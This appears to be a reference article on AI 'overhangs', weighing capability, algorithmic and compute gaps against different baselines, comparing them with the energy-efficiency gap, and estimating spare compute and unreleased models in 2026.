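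Using customers' habits as the actual state also changes which questions the overhang can help answer. OpenAI wants people to close the gap because it expects them to become more productive. Alfour fears that somebody will close it in a dangerous area before the testers notice. A typical customer's habits matter a great deal to economists who want to know how soon AI will change wages or output, but they are a poor guide to the risk of misuse, because one skilled attacker is enough to cause harm. A safety test should therefore assume the best use that anyone is likely to achieve, even if nearly every customer uses the model only for simple tasks.

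How quickly customers could catch up depends on what they are missing. According to OpenAI, 14 percent of active users at companies that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise had never used reasoning. OpenAI could change that in a day by making reasoning the default. But closing most of the adoption gap requires companies to reorganise their work, and as long as that takes years, that part of the gap would close too slowly to count as an overhang.

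## Is every unused possibility an overhang?

Customers who take years to learn what a model can do have a lot of slack, which means possibilities that are open to them but that they don't use. So does nearly everyone else who uses technology. Engines waste fuel, programs waste memory, and factories stand empty at night. A sceptic can therefore complain that "overhang" is just an alarming word for an ordinary condition. The argument goes like this:

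1. No technology ever reaches the limit of what is possible.
2. However good AI is at present, some baseline lies above it, so there is a gap.
3. If any such gap is an overhang, there is always an overhang, whether or not AI is about to jump.
4. A claim that is true in both situations can't help anyone tell them apart.

The word "overhang" also suggests a ledge of snow or rock about to fall on somebody, so people may hear a warning in a claim that doesn't contain one.

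The fourth step uses probability. Suppose AI jumps in one year out of ten, and there is a gap between current algorithms and the best possible ones in every year. Learning about this gap leaves the chance of a jump at 10 percent. Now suppose a narrower kind of gap, one that a particular company could close within a month, exists in 60 percent of the years with a jump but only 10 percent of the others. Learning about this narrower gap raises the chance of a jump to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09), or 40 percent.

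### From better algorithms to bad outcomes

A favourable review of hippke's chess study comes close to accepting the sceptic's third step. The reviewer valued *Measuring hardware overhang* for making the point that "progress of algorithms" itself implies a hardware overhang equivalent to more than ten years of improvement in chips. But progress in algorithms implies only some gap, and the ten-year figure came from hippke's measurements of one game. If such progress were enough to establish an overhang, every old computer would have had one when it was new, because people later wrote better programs. Nobody could have exploited the gap in 1994, because Stockfish 8 did not exist yet.

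The word "overhang" doesn't settle which input is ahead, either. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Prediction we are in an algorithmic overhang* noticed that Steven Byrnes had used "hardware overhang" for hardware that is far ahead of algorithms, while the post called the same situation an "algorithmic overhang". The commenter suggested "hardware-ahead-of-algorithms overhang" as a clearer name. This ambiguity helps the sceptic, because chips, data, money and algorithms almost never keep in step, and a writer who may pick any of them can almost always find one that is ahead.

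With a fixed baseline, though, an unused possibility can fail to be an overhang. A critic commenting on RobertM's *Against "argument from overhang risk"* described the 2023 chip shortage as a hardware "underhang", because NVIDIA was selling fewer chips than a competitive market would have supplied. In the same year, there was presumably an enormous gap between existing algorithms and the best possible ones. The complaint is right about claims with no stated baseline or with a baseline nobody could ever reach, but it is wrong about claims that could have turned out false.

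James Payor, who works on AI alignment, raised a more specific objection to OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023). In that post, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called it "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop the creation of superintelligence, arguing that the benefits are tremendous, the cost of building it falls every year, and more and more groups are trying. In *Governance of superintelligence by OpenAI*, a LessWrong discussion of the post, Payor asked for a proper explanation of why OpenAI should make AI as capable as possible as fast as possible.

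Another participant tried to supply one, building on Altman's claim that reaching AGI sooner leaves a smaller compute overhang. If it takes another five years for anyone to discover that language models can lead to AGI, somebody might then build it on the first attempt, after no public discussion and very little safety research.

Payor replied that the argument from an overhang to an outcome like "bad AI" seems flimsy. As Payor describes it, the usual argument relies on an imaginary developer who scales up recklessly at the end, and people use this developer to justify scaling up recklessly themselves. Payor also doubted that scaling would be so easy, because developers still had to work out suitable designs, training methods, software for the chips, data centres and data. By solving these problems and publicising the results, OpenAI was making scaling easier for any reckless developer who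 came later. Chipmakers had already begun to tailor their products to large models.

This objection is better than the general complaint because it identifies what is missing. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Computing Overhang* has the same weakness. It goes in a few sentences from AGIs that need only a small fraction of the available hardware to a possible existential risk. For the first to lead to the second, somebody has to run a great many copies, and the copies have to do something terrible that nobody stops.

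### Why slack can matter anyway

A permanent gap can still cause trouble if people plan as though it didn't exist. Alfour's worry about safety tests is an example.

Suppose a government wants to inspect every model at least as capable as one that takes 10^27 FLOP to train with today's methods, and that by the time any such rule comes into force, researchers have always found methods that need only a hundredth of the compute. The existence of better methods doesn't help forecast a jump, because it is true every year. But a threshold of 10^27 FLOP would be 100 times too high, and the government would miss models it wanted to inspect. One of RobertM's readers recommended large safety factors in compute limits for this reason. The reader was not worried about unlimited compute for models like GPT, but might worry about a hundredth as much for a design whose performance scaled very differently.

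The sceptic is right that the existence of a gap is uninformative, but its size can be very useful, just as a bridge engineer needs to know how strong the wind can get even though there is always some wind.

The participant who had defended OpenAI's reasoning gave Payor a different reply, arguing that if one developer passes up an opportunity, another will take it almost as competently and only slightly later. The overhang then speeds up progress, so any caution the second developer exercises has less time to work. The participant agreed that everyone would be safer if AI advanced far more slowly, and that adequate regulation could slow all developers at once. But voluntary restraint would require almost everyone to give up an immense opportunity, and the participant thought arranging this would be even harder than solving alignment.

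The effect of one developer's restraint depends on how much its rivals rely on its work. Suppose the leader would reach a dangerous level of AI in 24 months, and a rival is six months behind. If the leader stops and the rival continues at full speed, the rival gets there in 30 months, a delay of six months. But if the rival has been copying the leader's published methods and works at half speed without them, it needs 60 months, a delay of three years. The reply to Payor assumes something like the first case, while Payor's point about barriers to entry suggests the second. Neither offered evidence about how much rivals depended on OpenAI.

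Even if the first case is right, the reply supplies only part of the missing argument. It explains who would use the overhang, but the rival might be as careful as the leader, or the extra speed might be too small to matter.

### Four tests

The discussion above suggests that slack is a danger only if it meets four conditions. The list is this reference's own synthesis.

- **Reach.** Some particular person, company, government or AI system can use the slack with the equipment, money and knowledge it has or could soon get.
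- **Trigger.** Something is likely to make them start, such as a discovery, a fall in price or the end of a legal limit.
- **Speed.** They would finish before other people could notice and respond.
- **Harm.** The result would be bad, after allowing for any good it did.

The first condition excludes the best possible algorithms as long as nobody knows how to find them. It can also exclude hardware that looks plentiful. hippke points out that old 32-bit processors can use at most 4 GB of memory, so they can't run large models however many of them sit idle. If AGI needs a kind of chip that few people own, most of the world's existing computers add nothing to the overhang.

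The third condition compares the time needed to close the gap with the time needed to respond. Six months is fast if a government needs a year to write a rule, but slow if it has a rule ready and can enforce it in a week. This makes the condition stricter than the definition of an overhang, which requires only that people could close the gap quickly.

Slack can meet the first three conditions and still be harmless. In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, Newman (2026) recalls being startled by how quickly the World Wide Web went from an obscure technical standard to a household name. He later realised that most of what it needed was already in place. Many homes and offices had computers, many with modems for services such as AOL and CompuServe. This was a real overhang, with a clear trigger and rapid use, but few people would say the world should have been protected from it.

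Some slack even makes people safer. Payor uses "slack" for the margin that researchers gain when they understand their neural networks better, and complains that work on capabilities uses it all up, because somebody applies the new understanding to build a larger and more complicated network that nobody understands.

### Office software and idle chips

Suppose a company has 1,000 desktop computers, and its word processor and spreadsheet keep the processors busy 5 percent of the time. Better programmers could clearly make the software ten times as efficient, a gap of one order of magnitude, and the company could install the new version overnight. But customers have little reason to demand it while the old software is fast enough. If somebody did rewrite it, the processors would be idle 99.5 percent of the time instead of 95 percent. The company would have about 5 percent more spare computing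 power and slightly lower electricity bills. The case meets the first condition and perhaps the third, but there is no likely trigger and no harm.

For a more serious case, suppose a company owns idle AI chips that could supply 10^26 FLOP a month. With known methods, training a model that can break into most computer networks would take 10^27 FLOP, or ten months on these chips. Researchers then publish a method that achieves the same performance with a tenth of the compute at that scale. The company needs a month to get the method working and another month to train the model, while the government needs four months to find out what is happening and stop it.

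| Situation | Time until the model exists | Government's four-month response |
|---|---|---|
| Idle chips, old method | 10 months | 6 months to spare |
| New method, but no idle chips (6 months to buy them) | 8 months | 4 months to spare |
| Idle chips and the new method | 2 months | 2 months too late |

The idle chips and the method would be dangerous only together. A writer who counted only the chips would have called the first row an overhang and seen no more danger in the third row.

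| Condition | Inefficient office software | Idle chips and a newly published method |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Yes, the software's developer could rewrite it | Yes, if the company's engineers can apply the method |
| Trigger | Unlikely, since few customers would notice | Likely, since the model now costs a tenth as much |
| Speed | Nobody needs to respond | Two months, against a response time of four |
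| Harm | None | Severe, if the company misuses or loses control of the model |

Publication isn't always a trigger. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a change to the Transformer that reduces its memory needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 but tested it mainly on small models, for which memory wasn't a serious problem, so the benefit wasn't obvious. It became important as models grew, and developers used it in later ones such as Google's PaLM. The method had been public since 2019, so the trigger was the growth in model size, which a list of newly published methods would not have shown.

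The four conditions also show how quickly uncertainty adds up. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the company can use the method, an 80 percent chance that it then tries, a 50 percent chance that it then finishes before anybody can respond, and a 20 percent chance that the result is then catastrophic. The chance of catastrophe is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.072

or about 7 percent. That is much less than the word "overhang" might suggest, but far too high to ignore. If the government prepared in advance and cut the third figure to 10 percent, the total would drop to about 1.4 percent, even though the gap in compute would be exactly as large as before.

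### The economists' energy-efficiency gap

Economists and engineers have argued over a similar question about energy for decades. The AI writers discussed here don't make this comparison, but it is helpful because energy researchers have spent much longer asking what such a gap means.

Households and companies often fail to buy efficient equipment that seems to pay for itself. *Modeling the Economics of Greenhouse Gas Mitigation* (2011), a National Academies workshop summary, describes two views of this. Physicists, engineers and environmentalists keep finding profitable savings that nobody has made, and blame institutional, financial and information barriers. Economists tend to doubt that so many people would pass up a chance to save money.

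In *The Energy-Efficiency Gap*, Jaffe and Stavins (1994) showed that the two sides were partly measuring different things. They distinguished five meanings of the "optimal" level of energy efficiency, each with its own gap. The meanings differ in which obstacles the analyst imagines removing (encyclopedia entry, *Energy Efficiency Gap/Paradox and Market Barriers*). The last column of the table gives the closest AI equivalent of each.

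| Optimum | Obstacles removed | Closest AI baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' economic potential | Market failures that affect efficient equipment, such as poor information | What a well-informed developer would spend to maximise its own profit |
| Technologists' economic potential | Those, plus obstacles that are not market failures, such as inertia | What all customers would get from a model if they used the best known techniques |
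| Hypothetical potential | Those, plus failures in the wider energy market, such as distorted prices | What GATE's imaginary planner would spend |
| Narrow social optimum | Only the market failures that are worth the cost of removing | What customers would get after any training that was worth its cost |
| True social optimum | The same, but also counting pollution | What developers would spend if they also counted the risks to everyone else |

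The match is loose, and two of the AI baselines, a past trend and a world without a pause, have no equivalent in the table. Neither is an optimum, since AI could be exactly on trend while developers were spending far too much or far too little.

*Energy End Use Efficiency* (Lovins, 2005) ranks potential energy savings by size. The savings that the laws of physics allow are the largest, followed by those that technology allows, those worth making for society, and those worth making for a private owner. The first resembles the best possible algorithms, and the last resembles a developer's most profitable budget. A writer on AI who switches from the last to the first without saying so can make an overhang look many orders of magnitude larger.

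### Hidden costs

Savings can go unused without anybody making a mistake. In a companion paper, *Energy-Efficiency Investments and Public Policy* (1994), Jaffe and Stavins list explanations that involve no market failure. Learning about a technology takes time and money, people may value future savings much less than present ones, and a device that suits the average buyer may not suit everyone.

Suppose insulation costs $1,000 and saves $200 a year for ten years. For an owner who discounts future savings by 5 percent a year, they are worth about $1,540 today, so the insulation seems to offer a profit of $540. But each of these changes, by itself, would make it a bad investment:

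| What the first estimate left out | Value of savings | Total cost | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,540 | $1,000 | $540 profit |
| $600 worth of disruption and time spent finding a builder | $1,540 | $1,600 | $60 loss |
| An owner who discounts the future by 20 percent a year | $840 | $1,000 | $160 loss |
| An owner who heats the house half as much | $770 | $1,000 | $230 loss |

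The same could be true of a company that barely uses AI. To use it more, the company may have to check the model's work, retrain its staff and change its procedures, and a test of what the model can do doesn't measure that work. If it were counted, part of what OpenAI calls the capability overhang might disappear even though nobody had changed how they use AI.

Unmeasured costs may not explain every gap, though. Levine, Hirst and colleagues argued in *Energy Efficiency, Market Failures, and Government Policy* (1994) that the energy-efficiency gap is real and that some cases show little sign of hidden costs. The review *Energy Efficiency, the Free Market and Rationales for Government Intervention* (1996) found that sceptics had mostly failed to offer a testable alternative explanation. It concluded that people disagreed about policy because they differed over how large the barriers were, not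 whether they existed.

Later research has not produced a single answer. In *Assessing the Energy-Efficiency Gap*, Gerarden, Newell and Stavins (2017) sort the explanations into market failures, behavioural explanations, and errors in models and measurements. If the third kind is right, some of the apparent gap does not exist. Their earlier review with Robert Stowe, *An Assessment of the Energy-Efficiency Gap* (2015), found that most of the explanations rest on sound economic theory, but the strength of the evidence varies widely.

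Lovins (2018), in *How big is the energy efficiency resource*, argues that the opportunity to improve energy efficiency is several times larger than most experts acknowledge. He compares these experts to geologists who count only proven oil reserves and leave out undiscovered oil. Alfour similarly counted techniques that nobody has found yet. The larger figure may well be correct in both cases, but a company can't use a technique or burn oil that nobody has found.

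The main difference between the two debates is that energy researchers worry the gap will stay open, while people who write about AI overhangs worry that somebody will close it too fast. Considering the effects on other people also leads to opposite conclusions. Pollution is a reason to save more energy than a private owner would choose to, whereas the risk of catastrophe is a reason to develop AI more slowly than a private company would.

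Hidden costs are also less reassuring for AI, because they can vanish for everyone at once. Insulating each house takes a builder several days, however well people understand the work. If chips are idle because making them work together would take engineers a year, their owner is acting sensibly, and an economist would find no gap. But if somebody then publishes software that does the job in a week, every owner of similar chips can start using it the same day.

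## Was there a compute overhang in 2026?

Idle chips were hard to find in 2026. According to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, rental prices for the H100, by then four years old, had been falling but began to soar because customers wanted every chip they could get. Yet Steve Newman, who wrote the essay, also attributes the speed of AI progress to an overhang. The leading developers also had enough chips for much larger training runs than any publicly known. These claims are compatible because each is measured against a different baseline.

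### The factories that switched to AI

Newman measures the overhang against what the world could produce for AI by switching from other products. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and chip factories can change designs easily. There was also a vast amount of digital text to train on, and most office work had already moved to computers. Newman estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022.

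A thousandfold increase over the 52 months to May 2026 is ten doublings, or about one every five months. That is faster than the current pace, which Newman puts at one every seven months. Other data also suggest a slowdown. Epoch AI found that the capacity chipmakers added each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Newman thinks this overhang may run out within a few years because a factory that has switched to making chips for AI can't switch again. He expects AI to use most of the world's advanced chip manufacturing capacity by 2030, after which growth will depend on new factories and better chips. Memory may run short sooner. An analyst he cites forecast that AI would take more than half of all memory production in 2026 and 69 percent in 2027. By May the resulting shortage was already raising the prices of laptops and phones.

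If AI already has half of the memory, taking the rest would only double its supply, a gap of 0.3 orders of magnitude. If it has 69 percent, the gap is 0.16. Closing the gap in either case would leave no memory for phones, laptops or cars. Newman suggests that AI could then sustain its own growth by helping to design better chips and speed up research, but that would be a new source of progress, not part of the old overhang.

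### Who had the chips?

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. A chip that can do twice as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100 counts as two. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million of the 20 million were in use by then, and if they take six, about 12 million.

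Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) later gave estimates for five leading developers. The table compares them with the middle figure of 16 million.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% |
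| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 million | 38% |

Epoch AI concluded that the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. That holds for the middle estimate, but if only 12 million chips were running, the five would have had 51 percent. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain because outsiders don't know how their parent companies divide their chips.

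The other chips were already in use. Google uses about half of its machine-learning compute for cloud customers, and Meta needs many of its GPUs to choose what people see on Instagram. Smaller developers, image generators, biology and robotics probably account for much of the rest. A lab that wanted these chips would have to outbid the people already using them.

### How large could a training run have been?

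The calculation needs a chip's speed, the share of that speed that training achieves (its utilisation) and the length of the run. A comment on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* puts an H100 at 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second and assumes a utilisation of 40 percent. A run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, is realistic, since GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train according to Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. This gives

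training compute = chips × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ chips × 6.9 × 10^21 FLOP

The sizes of the actual runs are less certain. The largest run that Epoch AI lists trained xAI's Grok 4, a July 2025 model, with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the best models of early 2026 and names Anthropic's Claude Mythos as the most likely example.

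| Chips used for 100 days | H100 equivalents | Training compute | Gap from Nesov's estimate for 2026 | Gap from Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every AI chip in operation | 16 million | 1.1 × 10^29 FLOP | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| All of OpenAI's chips | 1.74 million | 1.2 × 10^28 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| The half that OpenAI used for research | 0.87 million | 6.0 × 10^27 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

The gaps are in orders of magnitude. Nesov estimates that about half of the gap in the first row lies between OpenAI and the rest of the world, and the other half between OpenAI's chips and a single run.

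Changing the assumptions moves these results by a few tenths. Halving the utilisation would lower every gap by 0.3, as would training with 16-bit numbers, which takes about twice as long. A nine-month run would raise them by 0.4. Epoch AI thinks much longer runs don't make economic sense. Using 12 or 20 million chips for the world total would change the first row by only 0.1.

Nesov's figure is the weakest part of the comparison. In the comment that supplied the chip speed, the same number comes from assuming that one run gets about 200,000 H100s for three months. That is 11 percent of OpenAI's chips, so the gap of 1.0 mostly reflects a guess about how a lab divides its hardware. Nesov also thinks that Mythos took no more than four times as much compute as Claude Opus 4, which would put Opus 4 at 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP or more. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26. If that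 estimate and Nesov's limit of four times are both right, Mythos took at most 6 × 10^26, and the gap in the second row rises to 1.3.

### Why labs don't use all their chips for one model

OpenAI would have had to shut down ChatGPT to train on all its chips. Final training runs took less than half of even its research compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI, which found the same at the much smaller Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the rest goes to experiments and producing training data.

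Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, considers such experiments essential before a long and costly run, because a company needs to be sure it has the right algorithm. xAI's Grok 4 took more than a third of the 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP that the company's Colossus 1 data centre could supply in 100 days, a gap of only 0.4 orders of magnitude. That maximum assumes the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s, Epoch AI's count for Colossus 1 in February 2025. Yet Transformer reports that evaluators didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and that some people suspect it lacked other labs' algorithmic improvements. A lab that gives up experiments to close the gap may therefore get a larger model that isn't much better.

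A larger run also needs more data. The comment on *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that an efficient model might train on about 120 tokens per active parameter (a parameter used to process a given token). At that ratio, a run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP would use about 160 trillion tokens, and a run on all the world's chips would use about 1.5 quadrillion. Nesov believes that developers have enough text for the smaller run but will start to run short in 2027.

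Nesov expects a training run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028, somewhat more than OpenAI's whole fleet could have managed in 100 days at the start of 2026. The run would have less than a quarter of the text it ideally needs, but Nesov guesses that the resulting model would still improve on Mythos by about as much as Mythos improved on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A reading of Anthropic's chart, posted under *My picture of the present in AI*, puts Mythos and Sonnet 4.5 16 points apart on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the recent rate of about 14 points a year, that is a little over a year of progress. So if a lab could have used all its chips well, the gap of one order of magnitude might have been worth roughly a year of progress.

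### What could a lab get within months?

A lab can also rent more chips. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which by then had the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. Newman's explanation is that xAI couldn't make use of the site. The deal is the clearest case of spare compute that year. In 100 days, Colossus 1 could have done about 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP, more than Nesov's estimate for the largest run. But it added only 25 percent, or 0.1 orders of magnitude, to the chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

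According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's total spending on compute rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter to an expected $6 billion in the second, and its later analysis estimated nearly $10 billion for the third. Part of that increase paid for higher prices, since hourly GPU rental prices were about 30 percent higher than at the start of the year. Even after adjusting for this, Anthropic could have more than doubled its compute in six months. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, which also means doubling every six months.

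If OpenAI had doubled its research chips by mid-2026 and put all of them into one run, that run would have reached 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP, a gap of 1.0. If it had kept three quarters of those chips for experiments, the gap would have been 0.4.

OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep growing for long by taking chips from other users. Together they had 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Starting from 20 percent, they could grow at most fivefold (0.7 orders of magnitude) by taking everyone else's share. In Epoch AI's illustration, they quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, and reach about 80 percent of the total in five years. After that, growing fourfold a year would require the whole industry to more than double its investment every year. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

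### Too little investment, or too much?

In early 2026, several AI labs told Albergotti (2026, *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*) that they feared they had bought too little compute. A few months earlier, people had worried about a bubble. Some labs had underestimated demand, and others had failed to secure enough chips, energy or data centres. OpenAI had shut down Sora, its video generator, to free up compute.

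The largest cloud companies (hyperscalers) were spending record amounts. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion and said even that wouldn't buy enough compute to meet demand. But Axios also reported that investor demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened after its heavy spending, while Anthropic had benefited from being more disciplined.

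Estimates of the shortage depend on how long people's requests are. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla calculated how much text the world's Blackwell chips, a recent NVIDIA generation, could produce with a large open model called Kimi K2.6. They compared this with rough estimates of demand, which ranged from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second.

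| Length of each request | Capacity, in tokens a second | Capacity divided by demand |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 5 to 100 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 1.5 to 30 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 0.13 to 2.5 |

There was more than enough compute to answer short questions, but long programming tasks could already have used all the available chips. Emberson and Sevilla estimated that capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. At those rates, even a fivefold surplus would disappear in about 18 months. In November Epoch AI reported that capacity for AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, which is faster than the earlier estimate but still less than half the growth in demand. However, the demand estimates are rough, and more efficient models could do some of the same work with less compute.

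The case that companies were spending too much is mainly about how they fund the spending. Bogaart and colleagues projected that the hyperscalers' capital spending would reach $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reported that this spending was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Jones argued in 2020 that technology companies could pay for a vastly larger model from their existing budgets, but by 2026 they were running out of cash to redirect and might have to borrow to keep expanding.

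These views conflict less than they seem to. Rising rents suggest that buying chips a year earlier was a good investment. But a project with a high expected return can still be dangerous to finance with debt, because the company has to repay its lenders even if profits fall short. Neither side has shown how much it would be rational to spend. GATE's planner would have spent $25 trillion in 2025, but that amount is optimal for an imaginary world rather than for a bondholder.

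More money wouldn't have bought many more chips within months. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC's customers were still asking for more. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) identifies the fast memory attached to each chip as perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. If investors had suddenly doubled their budgets, much of the extra money would probably have gone into higher prices.

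### Four baselines, one set of chips

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval from fourfold to sixfold. Extending the fivefold rate from Grok 4 to April 2026 predicts 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, 0.1 orders of magnitude above Nesov's estimate. Extending it from GPT-3 predicts 4.2 × 10^27 FLOP, 0.5 orders of magnitude above the estimate, though growth rates within the interval put that gap anywhere from −0.1 to 1.0. The runs of early 2026 were therefore close to the trend baseline or somewhat below it.

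Nobody had paused AI development, so the comparison with a world without a pause gives no gap. The other verdicts below use Nesov's figure for the actual run.

| Baseline | Gap, in orders of magnitude | Who could close it, and how fast | Overhang? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All existing AI chips | 1.9 | Nobody, unless a government seized the chips | No |
| Chips a lab could have within six months | 0.4 to 1.0 | The lab, if it gave up some or all of its experiments | Yes |
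| What investors would rationally fund | Unknown, and possibly negative | Chip and memory makers, over several years | No |
| Past trend in training compute | 0.1 from Grok 4, 0.5 from GPT-3 | A lab, with one larger run | Slight at most |

The second row matters most to a government that wants early warning of a much larger model. A lab could start a training run several times larger than any before it without ordering chips or building anything, so inspectors would need to monitor how the lab was using the chips it already had, as well as its purchases and construction sites. The row also matters to rival labs, because a company that agrees to slow down could quickly reverse its decision.

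The first row would change few decisions in an ordinary year. It could matter to a government considering a national AI project, because the government would have to deal with only a few owners. Five companies held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But a safety researcher wondering what OpenAI might train next quarter would learn very little from a total that includes the chips Amazon rents to customers and the chips that run Instagram's feed.

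Investors, lenders and bank regulators have good reason to argue about the third row, which also affects how fast compute will grow later in the decade. But it has little bearing on a sudden jump in 2026, when the factories were the limit. In the fourth row, whether the forecaster starts from Grok 4 or GPT-3 changes only the label, because the labs have the same chips and can do the same things with them either way.

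### Models that the public could not use

A different gap opened between the models companies had released and those they kept internal. In May, Newman noted that only Anthropic's engineers and outsiders working on cybersecurity could use Mythos. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* guessed that Mythos was about eight months of progress ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's earlier model.

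Anthropic's own scores give a rough idea of the gap at the end of the year. The unreleased model that Lifland pointed out in December was 6.9 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on the company's version of the capabilities index, or about six months of progress at 14 points a year. A gap in index points can't be converted to orders of magnitude because the index has no true zero. According to the website Globaia, METR's figure for Anthropic's progress was higher than the company's published figure, mainly because METR counted newer unreleased models.

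For the public, the gap between the best model they can use (the actual state) and the best model that exists (the baseline) is an overhang. A company could close it in a day by releasing the stronger model, and a thief who copied that model could close it at least for themselves. The labs have no such gap, since their employees already use the stronger models. The developer knows the unreleased model is stronger, though outsiders mostly don't, whereas better elicitation might reveal abilities that even the developer doesn't know about.

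A chip shortage might soften the jump, because if the new model took a lot of compute to run, the company might charge so much that few people could use it at first. Waiting would make the jump larger. If a company released nothing for a year while its internal models kept improving by 14 points a year, the gap would grow from about six months to about 18 months.

The gap also affects rival developers. Newman thinks early access may become a very important advantage for OpenAI and Anthropic, because their engineers can use the best coding agents to build the next models before anyone else has those agents.

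This gap should affect how governments write rules. If inspectors examine a model only when a company is about to release it, they will be months behind the models the company's own researchers are using, and they will never examine a model the company decides not to release.
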